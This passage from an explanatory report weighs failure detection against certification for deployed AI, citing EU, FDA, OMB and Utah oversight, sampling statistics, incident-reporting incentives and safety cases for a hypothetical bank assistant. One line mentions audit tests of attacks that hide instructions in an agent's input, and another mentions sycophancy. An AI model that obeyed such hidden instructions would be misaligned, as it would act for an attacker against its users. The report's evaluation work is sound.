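Even then, a listed system that is already in use will mostly stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that releases a loan assistant in 2027 and never redesigns it may avoid the high-risk duties for years, though avoiding them would be difficult if the assistant uses a language model that its supplier keeps replacing.

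The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Standards are meant to give providers a practical way to show compliance, and without them each company must decide for itself what counts as adequate testing. To ease the shortage of assessors, the amendment lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act itself to continue.

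The amendment also narrows the range of products covered. An AI component is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The definition excludes functions that solely assist users or add convenience, so it would normally exclude a language model that explains a machine's manual to its operator. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most requirements for machinery will move into the EU's machinery law, which must take over the contents of Articles 72 and 73.

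### General-purpose models have their own rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Companies that develop these models must document how they trained and tested them, and give useful information to businesses that build on them. The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

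These rules serve failure detection more than certification, because they set no pass mark. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July amendments did not defer them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026.

The duties apply to the model, not the bank's whole system, so a developer can test its model thoroughly and still learn nothing about last year's student fee schedule. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, such as a developer's own chatbot. The bank built its assistant on another company's model, so it would answer to national authorities.

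### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that most AI devices so far are in the moderate-risk class and that, unlike most traditional hardware, they are expected to change over their lifetime. A company that had to return to the FDA for every significant update might avoid improving its product.

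Since the end of 2022, federal law has let manufacturers avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided that it follows the protocol and each new version meets the protocol's criteria. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

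The plan is a form of certification in which the regulator approves the test before anyone knows the result. The manufacturer then supplies the evidence and applies the pass mark itself, so the details of the test matter. For example, the plan for a hypothetical device that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow a retrained version if it finds at least 90% of strokes in 500 new scans of stroke patients. A version whose true detection rate is 88% would pass about 9% of the time. If the company produced 12 such versions in a year and tested each on a new set of scans, the chance that at least one would pass is about 69%. A good plan therefore has to limit repeated attempts or account for them, as the bank must when it tests repeatedly.

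This approach suits a stroke detector better than a chat assistant, because the detector's developer can list the changes in advance and one or two error rates measure most of what matters. Switching a chat assistant to a new language model can change thousands of unrelated answers at once, and a company that rents its model may not control when the switch happens.

Many health chatbots are outside the FDA's device rules. The rules cover software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, so a general chatbot is usually not a device, even if people ask it about a rash. Congress has also excluded some tools that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice.

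### Measuring medical AI in real use

After a medical device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order manufacturers to collect and analyse data on some devices. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) reports that the agency considers this authority limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

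The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme that aims to detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and understand why its performance changes. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use, explicitly including generative AI.

In its reply, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) argued that existing device frameworks do not yet fully account for hallucinations and model drift. It wanted post-release evaluation standards that apply to vendors and developers and grow stricter with risk. Taylor (2026) reports that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may still have considerable freedom in what they measure.

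On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit health care safety organisation, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data, which ECRI will use to produce public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will take some time. The goal is to detect failures, namely drift and faulty integration, before they harm patients, although buyers may well read a public dashboard as a certificate.

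Whether they can do so safely depends on what the hospitals record. ECRI already runs a network through which clinicians report errors involving AI, but reports alone don't give a failure rate. The new project can estimate one only if hospitals also count how often the AI is used and check some results that nobody reported as errors.

Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure "rather than instant enforcement", and a poor score will not by itself remove a device from use, so hospitals will have to make that decision. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised buyers to decide how their staff will notice failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. Most of the more than 1,600 AI devices with FDA authorisation analyse medical images, so the first results may reveal little about language models.

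### Federal agencies that use AI

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set rules for the agencies' use of AI in Memorandum M-25-21. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact in writing and then monitor it continuously. They had a year to put these minimum practices in place.

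To monitor deployed AI, agencies must carry out tests and, where feasible, have people periodically review how it is working. They should look for harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights, and for changes in the system, its data or the setting in which staff use it. This is mostly failure detection, and each agency supplies the evidence about itself. If a system does not perform at an appropriate level, the agency must stop using it until it complies, or permanently if nobody can reduce the risk enough. Applying this rule requires a standard, but the memorandum leaves each agency to decide what "appropriate" means. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual practices in writing.

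The memorandum covers both language models and older kinds of AI, depending on what they do. A model whose assessment largely decides a disability claim would be high-impact. An assistant that tells callers which form to fill in would probably not be, even if it sent thousands of them to the wrong form.

### Certificates for organisations and for products

Companies can also buy voluntary certification. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation must decide what to measure, how and when, then evaluate the results and correct what goes wrong, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

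As a result, the bank could hold the certificate while its assistant made serious errors in 3% of conversations, if its staff had measured the breach, told managers and begun repairs. A different bank, whose assistant had an error rate of 0.2%, could be refused a certificate because it kept no records. The certificate supports a claim that the organisation is likely to notice and handle problems, but not a claim about the answers that customers get.

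AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents, includes repeated tests of the product. Its controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative driven by one small company, AIUC, so it lacks the standing of an international standard.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's management of AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
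| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Documents and records, plus technical tests of the agent |
| Who examines it | A certification body | An audit firm, which reports to AIUC |
| How often | A full audit every three years, with smaller ones each year | Controls every year, technical tests at least every quarter |
| After a bad result | The organisation must correct the fault or risk losing the certificate | The company repairs faults found in testing before it gets the certificate |

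The AIUC-1 intervals come from Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies obtain the certificate. If the bank released a new version every week, quarterly tests would cover 4 of its 52 versions a year. A customer who relies on the certificate should therefore check which agent, tools and model version the auditors examined, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

Sensiba, one of the audit firms, describes tests for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool use and attacks that hide instructions in an agent's input. The audited company then repairs the weaknesses before the final audit. These repairs are good for customers, but they change what a pass means. Suppose testers try 500 attacks on the bank's assistant, 15 succeed, and engineers block all 15. Rerunning the same 500 attacks would show that the known ones no longer work. The testers would need new attacks to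 estimate how often new ones succeed, and even those would not show how often the assistant gives ordinary customers a wrong fee.

### A staged trial in Utah

A regulator can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

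ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) differs slightly from the company's blog post. It reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that in the third a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

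How much would a clean record show? By the formula behind the rule of three, it would support these limits on the rate of serious errors, provided that the system stays the same, later patients resemble earlier ones and the reviewers miss nothing:

| Cases without a serious error | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
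|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

The first 100 cases could expose a badly flawed system but would be too few to meet even the bank's 1% standard, while all 500 would be enough. Even 500 cases would provide little evidence about a dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, which is one reason to begin with acne creams and exclude severe acne and oral medicines.

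The agreement target is less demanding than an error-free record. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets the target, but the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. A good system could also be stopped because it missed the target by chance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the target in the first 100 cases about one time in five. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since physicians who see the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it.

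The third stage combines random and targeted samples, if the 10% is drawn at random. Suppose Nolla issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and a fault makes two of them dangerous. A 10% sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, so the reviews of side effects would probably have to reveal the fault.

Nolla's results will not transfer easily to chat assistants. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the system selects only from preapproved treatments, using facial images and structured clinical data. It need not involve a language model, and it can fail in far fewer ways than an assistant that writes its own answers.

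An earlier Utah pilot is closer to the bank's case. In it, Doctronic renews prescriptions with a system that Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes as based on a large language model. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of renewals at random after that. If all 250 were free of serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate for that class would be 1.2%. A separate quota for each class is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about psychiatric drugs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

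Utah does not treat completing a stage of Nolla's pilot as certification. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months but says that this does not endorse or approve Nolla's technology. Nolla may not advertise the agreement as an endorsement or approval, or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Nolla supplies most of the evidence, though state-vetted auditors may receive anonymised data to validate the statistics. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began.

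Utah is already considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, published on 24 November, that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The first stage of Nolla's pilot appears to meet that definition, but the later stages do not, because a physician sees each prescription only after the AI has issued it, if at all.

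## Can one evaluation programme serve both aims?

In Utah's acne pilot, each physician review can catch a bad prescription and also counts towards the 95% agreement that Nolla needs before the state relaxes its supervision. The bank's reviewers already read hundreds of conversations a week to find faults, and the bank would similarly like to use those reviews to judge whether the assistant meets the 1% standard.

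### Which aim should come first?

Some evaluators would put failure detection first, because an assistant improves only when its failures are repaired. A bank that changes its prompts every week may also replace a version before it has finished certifying it, and the most harmful failures may be too rare for any practical sample to rule out. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* adds that an average over several criteria can dilute one critically low mark. Visitors may take the answers of the paper's lobby receptionist as the institution's official position, so one unauthorised promise could do harm however good the average was.

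A customer or regulator cannot judge whether the assistant is good enough from a list of repaired faults, because the list does not show the error rate. Engineers may also spend months fixing rare faults while a common one goes unfixed.

Putting certification first would give outsiders their answer and make the bank define a serious error before anyone had an interest in the result. Some decisions also depend mainly on the rate of serious errors. If 5% of conversations contained one, the bank should probably withdraw the assistant before spending a year on repairs. But random samples usually miss rare faults, and a test can detect only the kinds of failure it measures, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

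The bank can also pursue both aims and keep their evidence separate, using a random sample to support its claim about quality and a targeted sample to find failures to fix. The main objection is that an operator that can read only 300 conversations a week gets weaker evidence for each purpose if it divides them. The evidence is also hard to keep separate when the same few engineers see all of it.

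This third arrangement suits the bank best, because separation is easier than it seems. Live traffic supplies new random conversations every week, so staff can use a sample for the claim first and then give it to the engineers. Problems arise only if the engineers get the sample first. Targeted evidence can also refute the claim, though it cannot support it alone. If reviewers read 2,000 suspicious conversations and found 600 serious errors, the assistant would have exceeded its limit of 500 for the week, whatever the other 48,000 conversations contained.

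### Estimating the error rate from two samples

A targeted sample overstates the failure rate because staff choose it to contain failures. The bank can correct for this if it also samples the conversations that nobody suspected and knows how large each group is. Suppose its judge flags 2,000 of the week's 50,000 conversations, and reviewers read a random 400 from each group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
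|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the week | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Conversations read | 400 | 400 |
| Serious errors found | 80 | 2 |
| Error rate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Estimated serious errors in the week | 400 | 240 |

If the bank pooled the two samples, it would report 82 serious errors in 800 conversations, or 10.3%. That is far too high, because half of the reading came from a group that makes up only 4% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its size gives:

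(2,000 × 0.20 + 48,000 × 0.005) / 50,000 = 640 / 50,000 = 1.28%

This figure depends heavily on the two unflagged errors. Each of them represents 120 errors in the week's traffic, whereas each flagged error represents 5. The estimate would have been 1.04% if the reviewers had found one unflagged error, and 1.52% if they had found three.

The variance of the estimate confirms this. If W is a group's share of the traffic, p its error rate and n the number of conversations read, the group contributes W²p(1 − p)/n:

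- Flagged: 0.04² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 400 = 0.0000006
- Not flagged: 0.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 400 = 0.0000115

About 95% of the variance therefore comes from the unflagged group. A 95% confidence interval that allows for the small number of errors in that group runs from about 0.8% to 2.5%.

The bank cannot certify from this result that it meets the 1% standard. It cannot prove a breach either, because an error rate of 0.8% is still plausible. Even finding no errors in the unflagged sample would not have been enough for the bank to pass. The flagged conversations alone contain about 400 serious errors, so the other 48,000 can contain at most 100 if the bank is to meet the standard. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read 1,437 unflagged conversations without finding a single error.

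The design is still a good use of the reviewers' time. In a simple random sample of 800 conversations, they would expect to find about 10 serious errors, compared with 82 with this design. The estimated rate would also be slightly less precise, with a standard error of 0.40 percentage points instead of 0.35.

The two aims still call for different splits of the reading. If the reviewers read 150 flagged and 650 unflagged conversations, the standard error falls to 0.30 points, but they can expect to find only about 33 errors. A bank that is far from meeting its standard should probably prefer the equal split, since it needs to find faults to repair more than it needs a precise estimate. As the assistant gets closer to the standard, the reviewers should read more unflagged conversations and fewer flagged ones.

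The unflagged sample also helps detect failures. By these estimates, the judge flags 400 of the week's 640 serious errors and misses the other 240. The two errors that reviewers found among the unflagged conversations are examples of what it misses, so engineers should look at them early.

Pinterest runs a larger version of this design every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection instead of dividing posts into two groups. That chance rises with the post's views and with a risk score from another model, and each selected post counts in inverse proportion to it. Every post has at least a small chance of selection, so a harmful one that the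 risk model overlooks can still enter the sample. The risk score isn't used to judge whether a post breaks the rules, so a worse risk model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

A language model labels the selected posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. As with the bank's judge, false alarms can inflate the estimate when violations are rare. When the estimate rises suddenly, Pinterest staff therefore run the labelling again on the same posts, and experts check the posts that affect the estimate most.

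Dobi and colleagues also found that the estimated share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to use complaint counts as a failure rate. Pinterest keeps the estimated levels confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The system measures users' posts rather than a language model's answers, though the sampling method would be the same.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online discussions, supports using the judge to choose cases and people to grade them. It found that language models' labelling errors depended on a comment's place in the conversation, and that correcting for the models' measured error rates did not remove the resulting bias. It recommends using the model to guide which comments people label, and basing the reported result on those labels.

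### When engineers have already used the evidence

Suppose a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains 15 serious errors. Nine come from outdated documents and six have unrelated causes. Engineers withdraw the documents and add a line to the prompt for each of the other six errors. They then replay the 1,000 conversations and find no serious errors, which by the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 0.3%. But if each new line corrects only the question it was written for, the assistant will still make serious errors in about 0.6% of new conversations.

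Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even if nobody studies the individual failures. If the bank tries 20 prompts, each with a true error rate of 1.2%, on the same 1,000 conversations, the best one will typically show about 6 errors, or 0.6%. This assumes the prompts fail independently. Similar prompts usually share many errors, so the real gap between the best prompt's measured rate and its true rate would be smaller.

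The bank avoids both problems if its claim about a version uses only conversations from after the last repair. Reviewers can report a dangerous error before they finish counting, and the engineers can fix it the same day. The completed count still describes the old version, but the new version needs its own sample.

Before a release there is no live traffic to draw on, so fresh cases are scarcer. The bank can keep a set of cases that engineers never see and replace the set once its results have influenced a decision.

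### When a measure carries rewards or penalties

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named this as a major challenge for monitoring. Participants also named the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get.

Suppose a manager at the bank earns a bonus if the reported error rate is at most 1%, and the true rate is 1.2%. The manager could have the faults repaired, but could also persuade reviewers to call one in five serious errors "minor", which would lower the reported rate to 0.96% without any repairs. The manager could also make the assistant hand difficult conversations to human staff, which would remove them from the count. That might be good for customers, but it would make the assistant look better at answering questions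 than it is.

Reviewers who earn a bonus for each failure they find have a reason to report trivial ones and to split one fault into several. If the bank penalises engineers for the number of failures found, they have a reason to make the judge less sensitive. The number found may rise only because reviewers are searching harder, so it is a poor basis for bonuses or penalties.

The bank can reduce these pressures by fixing the definition of a serious error before the count begins and having people with no stake in the result regrade some of the "minor" errors. It should also report how many conversations the assistant handed over. These steps don't remove the incentive. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

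### Do penalties discourage people from looking?

A record of failures can hurt the company that keeps it. If a customer sues over bad mortgage advice, the bank's review notes may show that it had known about the fault for weeks. Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident can also discourage it from looking for incidents, although a separate duty to monitor works against this. Workshop participants told NIST that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason for withholding information. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of how hard companies look for failures.

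Aviation offers better evidence, because its safety reporting depends on people admitting to problems that nobody else may have noticed. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) notes that the number of reports halved between 1996 and 1998. Parliament changed the law in 2001 to make reporting mandatory, keep the reports confidential and protect people from prosecution based on what they reported. Flight safety reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

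The fall is stronger evidence about confidentiality than the rise, because the 2001 law changed three things at once. Some of the rise may also have been recovery from the earlier fall. If reporting had stayed at its 1998 level until the reform, a 75% increase would have brought it to only about 88% of the 1996 figure.

Dutch prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers over a near-collision in 1998. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon quotes Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, as saying that the case cut reporting by 50%.

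American air traffic controllers reported far more after a new non-punitive programme started. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, gives 8,474 reports through the programme in 2010. The most that controllers had sent directly to the older national system in any year since 2001 was 1,689. But the older system already offered protection from discipline, so protection alone can't explain the increase. The new programme also came with a labour agreement and local committees that investigated and resolved the reports.

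Evidence from health care is weaker. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared reporting rates at English hospital trusts with staff surveys. Rates were slightly higher at trusts whose staff said reports stayed confidential (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly lower at trusts that punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* found only four suitable studies of attempts to increase reporting. Two showed an increase, but the reviewers concluded the evidence was too limited to guide practice.

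Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses at an Egyptian hospital to respond fairly to errors, and staff nurses' scores for error reporting then rose sharply. The study had no comparison group, and the scores came from questionnaires. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous, confidential system. But *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, found no study that tracked how often staff actually reported incidents.

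Protection may also change the quality of reports more than their number. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an organisation of 1,400 people for two years as it replaced reports to line managers with confidential reports to a safety team. Under the old system, employees often confessed quickly, and a brief admission of "human error" ended the matter. One employee said a manager had encouraged an untrue account. After the change, reports became more numerous and more informative. Employees said this was mainly because they could now make a difference, and less because they were safe from punishment. The study rests on interviews at a single organisation, but it suggests that the bank should tell reviewers what happened to the faults they reported.

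People seem to report less when they see colleagues exposed or prosecuted. Protecting those who report probably helps, especially if someone acts on the reports, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Because the evidence concerns individuals, it supports protecting a bank employee who reports a mistake much more than it supports shielding the bank from customers' claims. The assistant's conversations are also recorded whether or not anyone volunteers a report, so the bank has records that an airline may lack, and its greater risk is that nobody chooses to read them.

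More reports do not mean a less safe service. Howell and colleagues found no significant association between a hospital trust's reporting rate and its death rate or patients' satisfaction. They advised against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety, although English regulators were doing so. A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. Reports of runway incursions by Danish private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, after a safety campaign. Christensen presents this as an improvement, and it may well be one, but pilots could also have become less willing to report.

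Denmark handled the conflict by keeping individual reports confidential and publishing annual summaries without names. The bank could similarly protect its staff's reports and publish a failure rate based on random samples, so the rate would not depend on whether staff admit mistakes.

### A maternal-health assistant that separates its evidence

MATRI is a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies for women in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. If a message suggests an emergency, the system should send advice written in advance by experts. Otherwise, a language model writes an answer from approved medical documents. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation programme with separate methods for different kinds of failure.

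To test whether MATRI recognises emergencies, experts wrote 150 patient profiles, and the team tested the system on messages based on each profile in all three languages. Of the 270 messages that required care, the system escalated 239, or 88.5%. It escalated 131 of 135 immediate emergencies, but 108 of 135 cases that needed care the same day. It also escalated 24 of the 180 messages that did not require care.

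The test uses a targeted sample because emergencies are rare in ordinary messages, and a random sample would have contained too few to measure how often the system misses them. But the test can't show how often the live service goes wrong. On the test, 91% of the escalations were correct, partly because 60% of the messages required care. If only 2% of live messages required care, and the system made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, only about 12% of its escalations would be correct.

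The 270 results are also not fully independent, because they come from 90 profiles, each in three languages. If the versions of each profile tend to succeed or fail together, the plausible range for the 88.5% widens from about 84–92% to about 80–94%.

For ordinary answers, an automated judge compared four versions of the system on 781 real questions. At first it agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, because it marked down admissions of ignorance and rejected correct guidelines specific to India. Agreement improved substantially once the team gave the judge the documents behind each answer and told it to check claims against them. Three maternal-health experts then graded 59 answers, though not every expert graded every answer. On medical correctness, the judge agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another (0.31 against 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and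 0 is chance). The judge is therefore more useful for comparing versions than for certifying that answers are correct.

The experts also reviewed all 17 real questions that had triggered a prepared response, and judged 15 of those decisions correct. A review of triggered cases can reveal false alarms, but any missed emergencies would be among the other 764 questions. The bank has the same problem if its reviewers read only flagged conversations.

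Since the launch in January 2026, staff have also reviewed live conversations every week. They remove duplicates and greetings, then look for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations, calculation errors and failures to use what the user said earlier. Jha and colleagues state that this review is for discovering recurring failures, not for estimating an overall accuracy or safety rate. They changed the procedure as they found new kinds of failure, and they do not treat the reviewers' risk labels as clinical judgements. These choices help staff find failures but would make any such rate unreliable, because the definition of a failure changes and, with duplicates removed, common questions no longer count in proportion to how often people ask them.

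The programme separates its two aims, but it does not certify the live service. The emergency test used GPT-4-Turbo to write answers, whereas the live service started with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change of model could matter a great deal, because 160 of the system's 263 escalations in the test came after the model had written its answer. To support a claim about missed emergencies in live use, the team would need to repeat the test with the current model and have clinicians review a random sample of live messages that the system did not escalate.

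### Letting live evidence challenge a standing claim

Evaluators who collect separate evidence for each aim still have to consider it together, because a failure discovered in July may undermine a claim made in June. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its four parts as the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

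UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, connects the safety case to live data. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that engineers attach a measure and a threshold to a claim in the safety case, so that a breach of the threshold means the claim no longer holds. Some of these indicators are lagging, such as a count of accidents. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

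The bank could build a small version for its assistant:

| Claim | Indicator | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of conversations contain a serious error | Serious errors in 300 random conversations a week | 8 or more | Stop making the claim and read a new random sample |
| The assistant quotes current fees | Answers that draw on an expired document | Any | Withdraw the document and find the affected customers |
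| Customers confirm the payee before every payment | Payments without a recorded confirmation | Any | Switch payments off |
| The judge flags most serious errors | Share of serious errors in the random samples that the judge had flagged | Under half in a quarter | Recalibrate the judge |

A breach prompts action on both aims. The bank suspends its claim, and engineers look for the cause. Ratiu and colleagues describe further responses for vehicles, from lowering their speed or shrinking their operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The bank could similarly stop the assistant from discussing mortgages but let it keep answering questions about opening hours.

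The rule that a breach disproves the claim is too strict for an indicator based on a sample. If the true error rate is 1%, the alarm at eight errors still sounds falsely about once every 87 weeks, so the bank should respond to that breach by suspending the claim and checking it. However, a single payment without confirmation does disprove the claim that customers confirm every payment.

The absence of a breach proves little, because a claim can be false while all its indicators look normal. Ratiu and colleagues stress that this can happen when the indicators miss some violations or when part of the argument has no indicators. They propose monitoring the indicators by looking for losses that no earlier indicator had predicted. If the bank's random sample produced eight serious errors while the checks on documents and payments stayed clear, some cause of error would have no indicator. These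 proposals are early work on vehicles, and the paper does not measure how many failures they would catch.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, adapt safety cases to generative models and agents. They link claims to live measurements so that staff can update the argument as new evidence arrives. Their example is a system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. Where nobody knows the right answer, they suggest arguing that a system is no worse than the process it replaces. The bank could support such a claim about mortgage advice by comparing the assistant with its human advisers.

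Lee, Zhu and colleagues also point out that traditional safety cases assume engineers can keep an approved system unchanged, whereas many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The bank would therefore need another indicator to show whether the assistant is still the version its reviewers tested. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the bank can send the assistant the same questions every day and suspend the claim when the answers change more than they usually do.

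## Who should do the evaluating, and at what cost?

The bank's claims and indicators require someone to read 300 random conversations a week, someone to find out why the assistant used an expired document, and someone with the authority to switch payments off. These jobs take different skills, and the engineer best able to repair a fault is usually the wrong person to announce that the assistant meets its standard.

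### Staff who find and repair failures

To find failures in its mortgage advice, the bank needs readers who know mortgages well enough to recognise a bad answer. For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends having a single expert make the final decisions about quality, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. This avoids long arguments over individual conversations. Engineers and product managers should read alongside the expert at first, because engineers notice failed document searches and product managers notice missing features.

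People without specialist knowledge can find failures too. The guide's examples include chatbots that lost track of the conversation when people sent several short texts in a row, and assistants that never asked what a vague request meant. Not knowing the language is a bigger obstacle, because translation can lose tone and meaning. A reviewer who knows both the language and the culture should therefore set the standard for the bank's Polish conversations.

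hamel.dev calls outsourcing this work "usually a big mistake". Outside labellers tend to judge superficially, and the company's own staff don't learn how their product fails. The guide makes exceptions for mechanical checks, translation and expertise that the company lacks. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its medical content. This advice comes from experience on projects, not from a comparison of in-house and outsourced teams.

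Someone also has to act on what the readers find. Participants in NIST's workshops asked Rao and colleagues who was responsible for fixing incidents, and who could act if monitoring found anything. If an unconfirmed payment sets off the bank's alarm at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody can switch payments off until 9 a.m. on Monday, the assistant will handle about 19,000 more conversations before then.

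### Staff who support a claim

Certifying a system's quality requires a written protocol, trained reviewers, a statistician, and some independence from anyone who benefits if the system passes. The statistician's work may take only a few days, but it has to come first because it sets the sample size and the number of errors allowed.

A single expert with the final word is a weakness here, since nobody can tell whether a second expert would have reached the same result. Where several people grade, hamel.dev recommends measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

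κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 random conversations:

| | Second reviewer: serious error | Second reviewer: no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: serious error | 3 | 2 |
| First reviewer: no serious error | 2 | 993 |

The two reviewers agree on 99.6% of the 1,000 conversations, but they would agree on about 99.0% if each had marked five at random, so kappa is only about 0.6. When one reviewer marks a serious error, the other agrees three times in five.

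Whether the assistant passes depends on how the bank handles this disagreement. The bank's test allows 4 errors in 1,000 conversations. The assistant passes with 3 errors if both reviewers must mark an error for it to count, but fails with 7 if either reviewer's mark is enough. It also fails if the bank uses only one reviewer, because each found 5.

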